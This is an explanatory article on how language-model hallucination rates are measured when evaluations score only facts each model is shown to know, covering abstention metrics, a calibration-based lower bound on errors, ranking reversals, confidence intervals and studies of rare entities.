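# Measuring hallucination only on facts a language model is known to know

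## Why an evaluation would ask only about what a model knows

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes by predicting what comes next. When someone asks it for a fact, it can give a false answer as fluently as a true one. Researchers call such answers hallucinations, though they disagree about what the word should cover. Many evaluations count hallucinations by giving every model the same fixed list of questions and checking the answers. Some evaluators first test which facts, or which people, places and works, each model knows, and then count wrong answers only on questions about those.

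Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, "What is the national animal of Greenland?" The question comes from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and the expected answer is the polar bear. When the prompt began with a few ordinary sample questions and answers, the model replied "Polar bear". When it began instead with the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate" and a single sample question, the model replied "Arctic fox". A hypothetical second model, whose training text never mentioned a national animal of Greenland, could also reply "Arctic fox" as a sensible guess, but no rewording of the question would lead it to answer "Polar bear".

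An ordinary test marks both replies wrong but doesn't show why they are wrong. The imagined model didn't know the answer, while Llama knew it and still answered wrongly. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind of hallucination HK− and the second HK+.

### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Both models faced a closed-book question, which is a factual question that a model must answer from memory, without search or supplied documents. ElephantBench, the test of little-known facts in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), uses the simplest form of this design, giving the model only the question. A correct answer must then come from either a lucky guess or the model's parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

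A model can also decline. Abstention is a reply in which the model says it does not know or is unsure, instead of answering. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, a benchmark of factual knowledge, told models to reply "unsure" when their confidence was low, and sorted every reply into one of three shares. Accuracy, A, is the share of questions with a right answer. M is the share with an abstention (the letter stands for "missing"). The hallucination rate, H, is the share with a wrong answer. The three add up to the whole, so

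H = 1 − A − M.

Suppose a model answers five of ten questions correctly, says "unsure" to two and answers three incorrectly. Then A = 0.5, M = 0.2 and H = 0.3.

The denominator here is all ten questions, but *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark, divides the wrong answers by the attempted answers only, which gives three out of eight, or 0.375, for the same ten replies. The gap is larger for a model that abstains nine times and gets its one attempt wrong, since its rate is 0.1 by the first method and 1.0 by the second. Both rates are valid, but a reader who does not know which one is reported can draw the opposite conclusion about the model.

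*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) objects that checking answers for accuracy lumps together confident wrong answers and wrong answers given with suitable uncertainty. H only partly addresses this objection. It excludes a plain "I don't know" from the count of wrong answers, but includes "I'm not sure, perhaps the Arctic fox" because that names an answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would exclude the hedged guess too. They reserve the word "hallucination" for confident wrong answers, arguing that a hedge at least warns the reader, and put hedged guesses and refusals together in a separate class.

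### Hallucination and factuality

H compares replies with an answer key, which describes the world. Bang and colleagues argue that this measures "factuality" rather than hallucination. They define factuality as agreement with the world as established sources record it, and hallucination as a failure to agree with what the model had access to, in its training data or in the text supplied with the question.

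Their example is a model whose training data end in September 2023. When someone asks it in December 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names the Tokyo Games of 2021. This is factually wrong, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it matches the training data, so by their definition the model has not hallucinated. "Cape Town" would be a hallucination, since that city has never hosted the Games and no sound training text says it has. An answer that is true of the world can also be a hallucination. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

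A closed-book question comes with no document, so an answer can be judged only by whether it agrees with the model's training data. Those data differ between models, so the same answer can't be judged the same way for each. If the question is where the latest Summer Olympics were held, "Tokyo" is an excusable answer from a model trained on data up to 2023, but a poor one from a model whose data cover the Paris Games. Ideally the evaluator would look up each question in each model's training data, but outsiders cannot do this for leading commercial models. Bang and colleagues instead draw their questions from Wikipedia, assuming that the training data of most advanced models include it. This is a reasonable assumption about what a model has been exposed to, but it is the same for every model, and a model may not retain what was on a page it was trained on.

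The other way to get a model-specific reference is to test each model's knowledge directly. This also makes the dispute over definitions mostly irrelevant. Once a model has shown it can answer a question correctly, its stored fact matches the answer key, so a wrong reply to that question contradicts both.

The dispute continues elsewhere. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every measure of hallucination assumes some reference for what is true and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. In their closed-book example, a model says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which actually went to Jon Fosse. Their rule for this case is that real-world facts override the model's memory. Under the same rule, the Tokyo answer counts as a hallucination regardless of when the training data end. On this view,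 the two camps have picked different references, and an evaluator should state clearly which one is in use.

### Deciding what a model knows

Nobody can inspect a model and list the facts it knows. Kim and colleagues note that when a model never produces a fact, an outside observer cannot tell whether the fact is stored but inaccessible or was never in the training data. An evaluation therefore has to define "knows" as passing a knowledge test, a procedure run before scoring that determines whether a model counts as knowing a fact or an entity.

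Tests of whether a model knows a fact vary a good deal in what they demand. The simplest is in *ERBench* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from databases of films, footballers, airports, songs and books. It asks each model questions such as "Do you know about the movie…?" and accepts the yes or no answer, so it relies on the model's report about itself. *HACK* poses the trivia question six times and counts the fact as known if all six answers are right. Kim and colleagues are far more lenient, and treat a fact as accessible if even one rewording of the question, change of instruction or change in how the software samples the model's words produces the right answer.

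More testing widens the gap between the strict and lenient rules. As the lenient rule's designers point out, more rewordings can only move a fact from "unknown" to "known" under that rule, whereas more repetitions under the strict rule can only remove facts from the known list. Lucky guesses are a problem for both rules. A polar bear is a fairly easy guess for an Arctic country, so a right answer to the Greenland question is weaker evidence of a stored fact than a correct birth date would be.

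In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) divide knowledge into encoding, which is having a fact stored, and recall, which is being able to produce it when asked. The title's empty shelves are facts a model never stored, and its lost keys are stored facts the model cannot recall.

### The case for filtering, and the case against

The two wrong answers about Greenland call for different fixes. When a model lacks a fact, Simhi and colleagues want it to consult outside sources or abstain. When the fact is already in its parameters, a better prompt or an intervention in its internal computation may be enough. Calderon and colleagues similarly suggest that developers use a larger model or broader training data for facts that a model never stored. For facts that it stored but cannot produce, they suggest work on the later stages of training, which affect how well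 a model uses what it has stored. A developer cannot choose between these fixes from a single error rate.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that people usually attribute closed-book errors to missing knowledge, and that the usual remedy, adding parameters and data, rests on that assumption. If the model already had the fact, this remedy is expensive and doesn't address the cause of the error. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend trying a handful of rewordings before attaching a search system to a model.

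A second argument is fairness. Oh and colleagues reason that an evaluator may want to skip a question if the model gets it wrong simply because it does not know the film or footballer involved, perhaps because its training data never included them. This matters most for long-tail entities, the people, places and works that text rarely mentions and that are therefore probably rare in training data. Catalogues consist mostly of such entities. Sun and colleagues ranked the titles in the film database IMDb by votes and divided the list into three parts with equal shares of the total popularity. The top part held 767 titles and the bottom part about 7.5 million. If an evaluator draws films at random from such a catalogue, almost all the questions will be about films that hardly anybody has discussed.

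The third argument is about comparing models. Models differ in architecture, training data and training methods, so they encounter and retain different information. Simhi and colleagues conclude from this that a test of parametric knowledge should be tailored to each model. Otherwise, identical questions can give one model an advantage. If one developer's training data cover football well and another's do not, a set of football questions will favour the first model, and its lower H may reflect what its developer collected more than how dependably the model uses what it has learned.

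However, users encounter errors both when a model knows the right answer and when it doesn't, and a person who reads "Arctic fox" gets the wrong animal either way. Removing the questions a model can't answer can also hide the worse kind of error. A model that invents an answer whenever it doesn't know one can score the same on the remaining questions as a model that admits ignorance, which is why other tests deliberately ask models questions they cannot answer.

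### Three sets of questions

Giving each model its own list deals with the unequal exam and creates another difficulty, since the models no longer answer the same questions. Evaluators can choose among three sets:

- **All questions**: every question in the benchmark, whatever the model knows.
- **Own known set**: the questions whose facts or entities one particular model passes the knowledge test on. Each model has a different one.
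- **Commonly known set**: the questions that every compared model passes the knowledge test on, which is the intersection of their own known sets.

The ten questions from before, numbered 1 to 10, can show the difference. The first model passes the knowledge test on questions 1 to 6. It answers 1 to 5 correctly, gets 6 wrong, says "unsure" to 7 and 8, and gets 9 and 10 wrong. A second model passes the test on questions 3 to 10 and never abstains. It answers 3 to 9 correctly, gets 10 wrong, and also gets 1 and 2 wrong. Both models pass the test on questions 3 to 6.

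| Question set | First model: wrong answers | H | Second model: wrong answers | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 3 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Own known set | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 1 of 8 | 0.13 |
| Commonly known set | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |

The numbers are invented and too small to support conclusions about real models, but the arithmetic is the same at any size. The two models tie when scored on all questions. Each made one error despite knowledge and two from ignorance, but the overall score doesn't separate the two kinds. Scoring each model on its own known set isolates the error despite knowledge, but divides it by a different number for each model. The commonly known set compares both models on identical questions, but it discards six of the ten, including the one on which the second model failed to use what it knew. Adding a third model could shrink that set further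 but never enlarge it. Oh and colleagues report scores on all three sets.

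## The statistics: how the choice of questions changes an error rate

In the ten-question example, each model gave wrong answers to several questions about facts it didn't know. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and his co-authors have worked out why language models make such errors and roughly the minimum number to expect.

### Facts with no pattern behind them

Some facts follow from a rule. A model that has learned how decimals work can tell that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen the two numbers before. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the publication year of *The Shining*, 1977. No rule makes it 1977 rather than 1978, so a model can learn the year only from text that states it. The theory's term for such facts is "arbitrary", and its standard example is people's birthdays.

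Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that calibrated base models must produce false statements about arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training data. A base model has been trained only to predict the next word of text. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, as when it rains on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance. The result holds for any model architecture, even if the training data contain no errors.

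The share of facts that appear only once in the training data gives an estimate of how often a question will concern a fact the model has never seen. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of these concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't contain that birthday. So the next birthday question from the same source also has about a 20% chance of concerning a birthday that training never covered. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

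The model may well recall all 200 birthdays that appeared once in its training text. We expect its errors to be on birthdays it never saw. Birthday questions in the training text are answered with dates, so a calibrated model gives dates about as often, and a random date is wrong 364 times in 365.

### The bound and its conditions

The original proof had no questions in it and no way to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, added both. In their setting each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a list of possible answers independently of every other question. There is one way to write each answer, the training data are free of errors, and "I don't know" always counts as valid. The questions put to the model come in the same proportions as those in training. Then, with a probability of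 at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here err is the share of replies that are wrong, N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in training divided by N. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which for birthdays is 364. δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the replies to which the model gives a probability above 1/E occur in the training text and how often they occur in the model's own output. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the two frequencies differed, training could still improve the model's predictions simply by scaling those probabilities up or down.

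Suppose the facts are birthdays, the singleton rate is 20%, and the model is perfectly calibrated. With a hundred million training examples, the second and third terms subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the model must get at least 18.0% wrong. This lower bound drops to 7.7% with one million examples, and with ten thousand it is negative and so uninformative. The same theorem also shows that a calibrated model that recalls everything it saw and otherwise picks a random date has an error rate of at most about 20%, so with enough data the lower bound is nearly exact.

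The denominator of sr is the number of statements in the training data, which is easy to confuse with the number of distinct facts. Suppose the data give 1,000 people's birthdays, 200 of them once and 800 of them a hundred times each. One birthday in five appears only once, but the data hold 80,200 statements, so sr is about 0.25%. When Kalai and colleagues write that a model should err on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% appear exactly once, the safe reading is 20% of statements. The bound applies when questions come up as often as they do in the training text, where Einstein's birthday appears far more often than that of someone recorded only in an obituary. If names are drawn evenly from a catalogue made up mostly of people recorded only in an obituary, the same model's error rate can be far above sr.

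The bound does not cover every error. Country capitals all appear many times in the training text, so sr is zero and the formula guarantees no minimum error rate, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Book and article references also tend to appear repeatedly, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers, yet they have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may store them less reliably than a database built from the same text would. In the terms used here, the bound covers errors from ignorance, and errors despite knowledge add to the total.

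### How abstention escapes the bound

A model can avoid all of these errors by declining to answer. Under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models," *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the same work, describes a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

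The formula still holds for such a system, but δ must be larger. In the example with a hundred million training examples, δ must be at least 0.18 if the error rate is zero. The training text answers those questions with dates and the system doesn't, so the system no longer matches the text. For that reason, Kalai and colleagues expect a well-behaved model to be poorly calibrated in this narrow sense. Adding more "I don't know" replies to the training text would not be enough, because a calibrated model would learn to abstain about as often as the writers did, even though its gaps in knowledge differ from theirs.

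Later training can teach a model to abstain, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. But most benchmarks give an abstention zero points, the same as a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Developers who select models by accuracy will therefore tend to choose models that guess instead of abstaining.

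### Tests of the theory

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first used bigram models, which choose each word based only on the previous one, and trained each on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. That slope of one half is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

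They then trained small neural language models on invented biographies and deliberately disturbed the models' calibration. For T5-Small, with 27.65% of facts seen once, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. False statements fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on prompted recall stayed about the same. In two GPT-2 models, the same late repetition made the results worse, but early repetition reduced false statements by 8–10%. These results support the theory's account of calibration more than they support using repetition to reduce false statements.

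Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. According to Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, hallucination depends on whether the model produces statements that were not in its training data. If it does, some will very probably be false, and more training data alone won't remove them. Their proof, like the original one, assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues drop that assumption because in science some untested candidates are much more plausible than others. Possible answers to trivia questions, such as the Greenland question, also differ in plausibility. When facts are partly guessable, the share a model has never seen overstates its error rate.

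### Total error as a weighted average

The theory predicts errors on facts a model lacks, and a benchmark mixes those with facts it has. Let k be the share of questions that the model passes the knowledge test on. Then

H = k × (error rate on known facts) + (1 − k) × (error rate on unknown facts),

where each error rate is wrong answers divided by the questions in that group. This is plain bookkeeping, and it holds for any knowledge test, good or bad. Abstention mostly affects the second error rate: a model that says "I don't know" to everything it lacks brings it to zero, and one that always guesses leaves it near 100% for facts like birthdays.

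Suppose a model errs on 4% of the facts it knows and 40% of those it doesn't. If it knows half the facts on a list, its hallucination rate H is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 40% = 22%. If the list has more famous facts and the model knows nine tenths of them, H is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.6%. An evaluator can therefore reduce the same model's hallucination rate by about two thirds just by asking about more famous facts.

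*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) looked for this kind of effect in ordinary benchmarks by repeatedly assembling sets of about a thousand questions in four ways, which gave different mixes of subjects. Scores shifted with the mix, and some pairs of models swapped order in the ranking.

### Two models and three rankings

Even with a fixed list of facts, the evaluator has to decide which ones to score. Suppose the list has 1,000 facts. Model A knows 900 of them, model B knows 500, and both know 450.

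| Facts | A: wrong answers | A: error rate | B: wrong answers | B: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonly known set | 9 of 450 | 2% | 18 of 450 | 4% |
| Known to this model but not the other | 81 of 450 | 18% | 2 of 50 | 4% |
| Own known set (the two rows above) | 90 of 900 | 10% | 20 of 500 | 4% |
| Unknown to this model | 60 of 100 | 60% | 200 of 500 | 40% |
| All questions | 150 of 1,000 | 15% | 220 of 1,000 | 22% |

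Which model ranks better depends on the questions counted, even when the models' answers stay the same. A has the lower error rate over all questions, at 15% against 22% for B. The decomposition gives the same totals: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% for A, and 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 40% for B. B has the lower rate when each model is scored on its own known set, at 4% against 10% for A. A has the lower rate on the commonly known set, at 2% against 4% for B.

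This happens because the two models' own known sets contain different questions. Half of A's set consists of facts that B doesn't know. Facts that another model failed to learn are likely to be more obscure, and A is likely to recall obscure facts less reliably. In the example, it gets 18% of them wrong. B's set consists almost entirely of facts that A also knows. A's wider knowledge therefore raises its error rate, because every obscure fact it half-learns is added to its own test but not to B's.

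If B's 200 errors from ignorance are spread evenly over the 500 facts it doesn't know, about 180 of them fall on the 450 facts that only A knows. A made 81 errors on those same facts. Scoring each model only on the facts it knows counts A's 81 errors but leaves out B's 180.

We can check whether the mix explains the gap by giving both models the same mix. B's known set is 90% common facts and 10% others. On that mix, A's overall error rate would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 18% = 3.6%, slightly lower than B's 4%.

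The example resembles Simpson's reversal, which *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) describes as one model being better in every case but worse overall. It differs because A does worse than B on the facts that only one of them knows. It would be a full reversal if B erred on 10 of its 50 other facts instead of 2, which would raise its error rate to 20% on those facts and 5.6% on its own known set. A would then have a lower error rate than B on both the shared facts (2% against 4%) and the facts only one model knows (18% against 20%), but a higher rate when each model is tested on its own known set (10% against 5.6%).

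All three rankings are correct. The 15% and 22% figures are most useful for choosing a model to answer questions like these 1,000. A model's own known set is most useful for measuring how often that model errs on facts it knows. The commonly known set is the fairest for comparing two models' errors on known facts, but it excludes A's 81 errors on more obscure material.

### When the knowledge test is wrong

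All of this assumes that the knowledge test sorts facts correctly. Suppose instead that an evaluator has a list of 1,000 "known" facts and that the model doesn't know 100 of them. If it errs on 2% of the facts it knows and 80% of those it doesn't, it makes 18 errors on the first group and 80 on the second, or 98 in all. The evaluator would report an error rate of 9.8% on known facts, when the true rate is 2%. Over four fifths of the reported errors come from ignorance, which the test was meant to filter out.

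A much smaller mistake in the list is enough to distort the result. With 25 unknown facts on the list, the model makes on average 20 errors on those and 19.5 on the 975 known facts, so about half the errors come from facts it doesn't know. In general, the more accurate a model is on what it knows, the fewer unknown facts the list can contain before they distort the error rate.

Mislabelled facts can also make equally reliable models look different. If a second model has the same two error rates but only 20 mislabelled facts in 1,000, its observed rate is about 3.6%, against 9.8% for the first. A reader would conclude that the second model uses its knowledge far more dependably, when the models differ only in how many facts wrongly passed the test.

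An evaluator who knew the share of mislabelled facts could subtract their effect, but a small error in that share can change the result a lot. Using the correct share of 10% gives the true error rate of 2%, while using an estimate of 8% gives 3.7%, nearly double.

The likelihood of contamination on this scale depends on the test. A yes-or-no question such as ERBench's is vulnerable because a model may answer yes about a film when it has learned little more than the title, and then get the director wrong. Repeated questioning is safer. Simhi and colleagues collect six answers to each question, one made by choosing the most likely word at each step and five with some randomness. Their models got all six right on about 66% of TriviaQA questions and none right on about 30%, with under 6% in between. On Natural Questions, another question set, the shares were about 31% and 62%. Since so few questions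 fall in between, requiring six right answers instead of one only slightly changes which questions count as known.

A lucky guess can still pass all six rounds, but it distorts the error rate less than a false yes does, because the model will probably repeat the guess during scoring and be marked correct. A strict test also wrongly excludes facts that the model knows only weakly. Those are the facts it is most likely to get wrong later, so excluding them makes errors despite knowledge look rarer than they are.

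### Small common sets

In the two-model example, A makes 9 errors on the 450 commonly known facts and B makes 18. If those facts are a sample from a larger pool, another sample would have given somewhat different counts. The standard error is the usual measure of this variation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives it for right-or-wrong data as √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the observed rate and N is the number of questions. It is 0.7 percentage points for A and 0.9 for B. If the two models had answered separate samples, a 95% confidence interval for the 2-point gap would run from about −0.2 to 4.2, which includes zero.

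But both models answered the same questions, which is an advantage of the commonly known set. Only the questions where one model is right and the other is wrong help show which is better. Suppose A makes 9 errors and B makes 18. If B also missed every question A missed, the models disagree on 9 questions and A is right on all of them. Two equally good models would split 9 disagreements that unevenly only once in 256 times. If the models missed no questions in common, they disagree on 27, with A right on 18 and B right on 9. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about once in eight times. The first case is good evidence that A is better and the second is weak evidence, even though the error totals are the same. An evaluator should therefore publish the answers question by question, or at least the number of disagreements.

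Real models fall between these extremes. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, reports an overlap in factual hallucinations of 65.8% between two DeepSeek models and 66.8% between two versions of Grok 4. GPT-5's overlap with other models was often below 35%. Asking models the same questions will therefore improve the precision of a comparison most when the models come from the same family.

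If a third model, C, knows only 60 of the 1,000 facts, and 50 of those are in the set that A and B share, adding it to the comparison shrinks the commonly known set from 450 facts to 50. The common set can never be larger than the set known by the model that knows the least. A and B are now compared on eight ninths fewer questions because of a model that may not interest anyone comparing them. If their error rates stay the same, A makes one error and B makes two, so their ranking depends on a single question.

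The standard formula is also unreliable on sets of this size. If A makes no errors on the 50 questions, its standard error is zero, as though the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues tested the formula on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true rates. With 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. The formula is least accurate for rates near 0% or 100%, and testing only known facts pushes error rates towards 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7.1% for no errors in 50, from 0.4% to 10.5% for one, and from 1.1% to 13.5% for two, so this measure can't distinguish A from B. For the gap between two models on the same questions, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a method by Bonett and Price, whose intervals contained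 the true gap more than 90% of the time in every small-sample test.

Even a count of 50 questions may overstate the evidence. If the questions come in groups of five about ten films, a model that confuses one film with another may miss all five, and in the extreme case 50 questions provide only as much evidence as ten. Rewordings of one question raise the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses it by resampling whole questions, with all their rewordings, to estimate uncertainty. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found standard errors "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests.

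Adding C changes which facts remain as well as how many. A weak model probably knows the most famous ones, so A and B may both make almost no errors on the 50 that are left, and the difference between them disappears. Scores on a commonly known set therefore depend on which models were tested, and can't be compared between studies that tested different models. Close rankings can change even without a shift towards famous facts. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored models on half of the questions in WinoGrande, a common-sense test, choosing those that least favoured particular model families. About a third of the model pairs that had been within one point of each other swapped order, and random selections of questions produced a similar rate.

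An evaluator could instead compare each pair of models on the facts that both know, so that C doesn't shrink the set for A and B. But the results need not form a ranking. For example, A can beat B on the facts they share, B can beat C on theirs, and C can beat A on a third set. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, to 36 for nine models, which makes it more likely that some gap is due to luck. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and adjusted for all 36 comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

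## Studies of popularity: do rare entities raise the error rate?

As questions move from famous facts to obscure ones, a model knows fewer of the answers. Its hallucination rate H should rise, unless it abstains on enough of the questions it can't answer. To test this, researchers sort people, places and works by popularity, divide the list into groups, ask the model the same kinds of questions about each group and compare the scores.

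### Ways to measure popularity

Ideally, researchers would sort facts by how often each appeared in a model's training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) came closest to this. The team ran entity linking, which identifies the person, place or thing a phrase refers to, over large training sets. They then counted the documents that mention both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer. The method needs public training data, and it overcounts, because a page can mention both Marie Curie and Warsaw without stating that she was born there.

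For most commercial models, evaluators have to use public proxies instead. Wikipedia page views measure how many people look something up, which can differ a lot from how much people have written about it. The number of statements in Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, depends on what its contributors chose to enter. Sun and colleagues used votes for films, reader ratings for books, citations for academic articles and, for general knowledge, the number of database facts that mention the entity. They gave people in the film industry the combined votes of the titles they are known for, so anyone known for *The Matrix* gets all of its votes. One of them, Debbi Datz-Pyle, ranked in the top tenth of the most popular group. GPT-4 answered "unknown" when asked for the year of Datz-Pyle's death, even when the prompt told it to guess.

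Popularity proxies based on Wikipedia cannot be computed for an entity without a page. For *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected 7,917 names that people had mentioned in real conversations with chatbots, and 52% had no Wikipedia page. Models consistently made more false statements about those, so a study restricted to Wikipedia leaves out the harder half of these names. Zhao and colleagues estimated rarity from perplexity, which measures how improbable a name is under a language model when no context is given. This works for anything with a name, but it probably picks up odd spelling as well as rarity, so a much-studied cell line called SKBR3 could look more obscure than it is.

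### Accuracy falls, but errors can go either way

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found that questions about popular subjects often dominate older question sets, which makes those sets poorly suited to studying how popularity affects error rates. They built PopQA from randomly chosen Wikidata facts of 16 types, such as a person's occupation, and wrote a question template for each type, so that a question about an obscure novelist has the same wording as one about a famous novelist.

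Both teams found that accuracy falls with rarity. Kandpal and colleagues saw this in several question sets and in models of up to 176 billion parameters, and they report both correlational and causal evidence that the number of relevant training documents affects accuracy. Larger models did better on rare facts, but they estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

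When accuracy falls, accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model gave more wrong answers or abstained more often. Sun and colleagues generated about 18,000 questions for their benchmark Head-to-Tail and divided them equally into three groups, head, torso and tail, from most to least popular.

| Model | Reply | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Right (A) | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
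| | Wrong (H) | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| | Abstained (M) | 36.3% | 46.9% | 65.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Right (A) | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| | Wrong (H) | 30.3% | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| | Abstained (M) | 53.5% | 53.8% | 55.4% |

Accuracy fell from popular ("head") to rare ("tail") entities in all 16 models tested. Over the same range, the hallucination rate rose in 11 models, including Llama 2, and fell in five, including GPT-4.

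The hallucination rate rises only if accuracy falls more than abstention rises. From head to tail entities, GPT-4's accuracy fell 21 points and its abstention rate rose 29, so its hallucination rate fell 7 points. Llama 2's accuracy fell 10 points and its abstention rate rose only 2, so its hallucination rate rose 8 points.

The difference is clearer among the questions that each model failed to answer correctly. In the head, GPT-4 abstained on 61% of these and Llama 2 on 64%. In the tail, where the questions were harder, GPT-4's abstention rate rose to 80%, while Llama 2's fell to 59%. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model with some ability to recognize gaps in its knowledge becomes less confident on such questions and so makes fewer errors.

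GPT-4 answered a smaller share of questions wrongly for obscure entities than for famous ones, because it so often declined to answer about the obscure ones. But as a share of attempted answers, its errors rose from 37% in the head to 46% in the tail, while Llama 2's rose from 65% to 86%.

The prompt also affects these figures. With the standard prompt, which included one answerable sample question about the capital of China, ChatGPT was wrong on 10.5% of tail questions. When Sun and colleagues replaced the sample with one built from the same template as the question being asked, the error rate rose to 20.2%. They suspect that the closer example made the model more confident. Tail accuracy also rose, from 9.5% to 15.4%.

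Bang and colleagues found a similar split with newer models and a different proxy. They ranked Wikipedia pages by harmonic centrality, which is high for pages that many others can reach through few links, and asked questions about pages at ten levels of centrality. Llama 3.1 405B abstained on 57% of the questions, most often on those about the least central pages, and its error rate among attempted answers stayed fairly flat. GPT-4o abstained on only 4%, and its error rate among attempted answers was higher for less central pages.

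### Asking for everything a model knows

With a fixed question, the evaluator has to choose which fact to ask about. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) instead gives the model the name of an entity and asks for every fact the model knows about that entity. The model replies with a list of short statements, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Robbie Ryan, birth year, 1970". The prompt tells the model to return an empty list if it doesn't know the entity.

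The reference for checking the list consists of the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's facts that the list covers. Another language model judges both, and it agreed with human judgments on 80% of a sample of 200.

The popularity test grouped entities by their number of Wikidata statements. About 62% had fewer than 20, 33% had 20 to 49, and 5% had 50 or more. Three models were tested on 200 entities drawn from each group.

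| Model | Measure | Fewer than 20 | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| | Recall | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.630 |
| | Recall | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.542 |
| | Recall | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.081 |

GPT-5.4's recall rose by more than half from the least to the most popular group, while its precision changed little. Each precision figure is based on a sample of 1,000 statements, and the standard formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 7.2 points for the 3.5-point difference between the least and most popular groups. The true interval is wider, because several statements come from the same entity. DeepSeek's precision rose by 11.8 points, which is much harder to explain by chance, and its recall rose too. Llama 4 Scout covered less than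 a tenth of the reference in every group, and popularity made little difference to it.

On rare entities, GPT-5.4 left out more of what the reference contained, but what it did include was about as well supported as it was for popular entities. DeepSeek also left out more, and a larger share of what it included lacked support. The two models would therefore look much alike if a test measured only coverage. A test that counted only unsupported statements would find almost no effect of popularity on GPT-5.4.

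These numbers are hard to read as error rates because a statement lowers precision both when the reference contradicts it and when the retrieved passages don't settle whether it is true. In the main ranking of 20 models, the judge found 11.5% of statements contradicted and 24.2% undecided. True statements about obscure subjects are less likely to appear in 20 web documents, so precision may look too low for the least popular group. This can't easily explain all of DeepSeek's drop, since GPT-5.4 was checked against the same references and its precision fell only a little.

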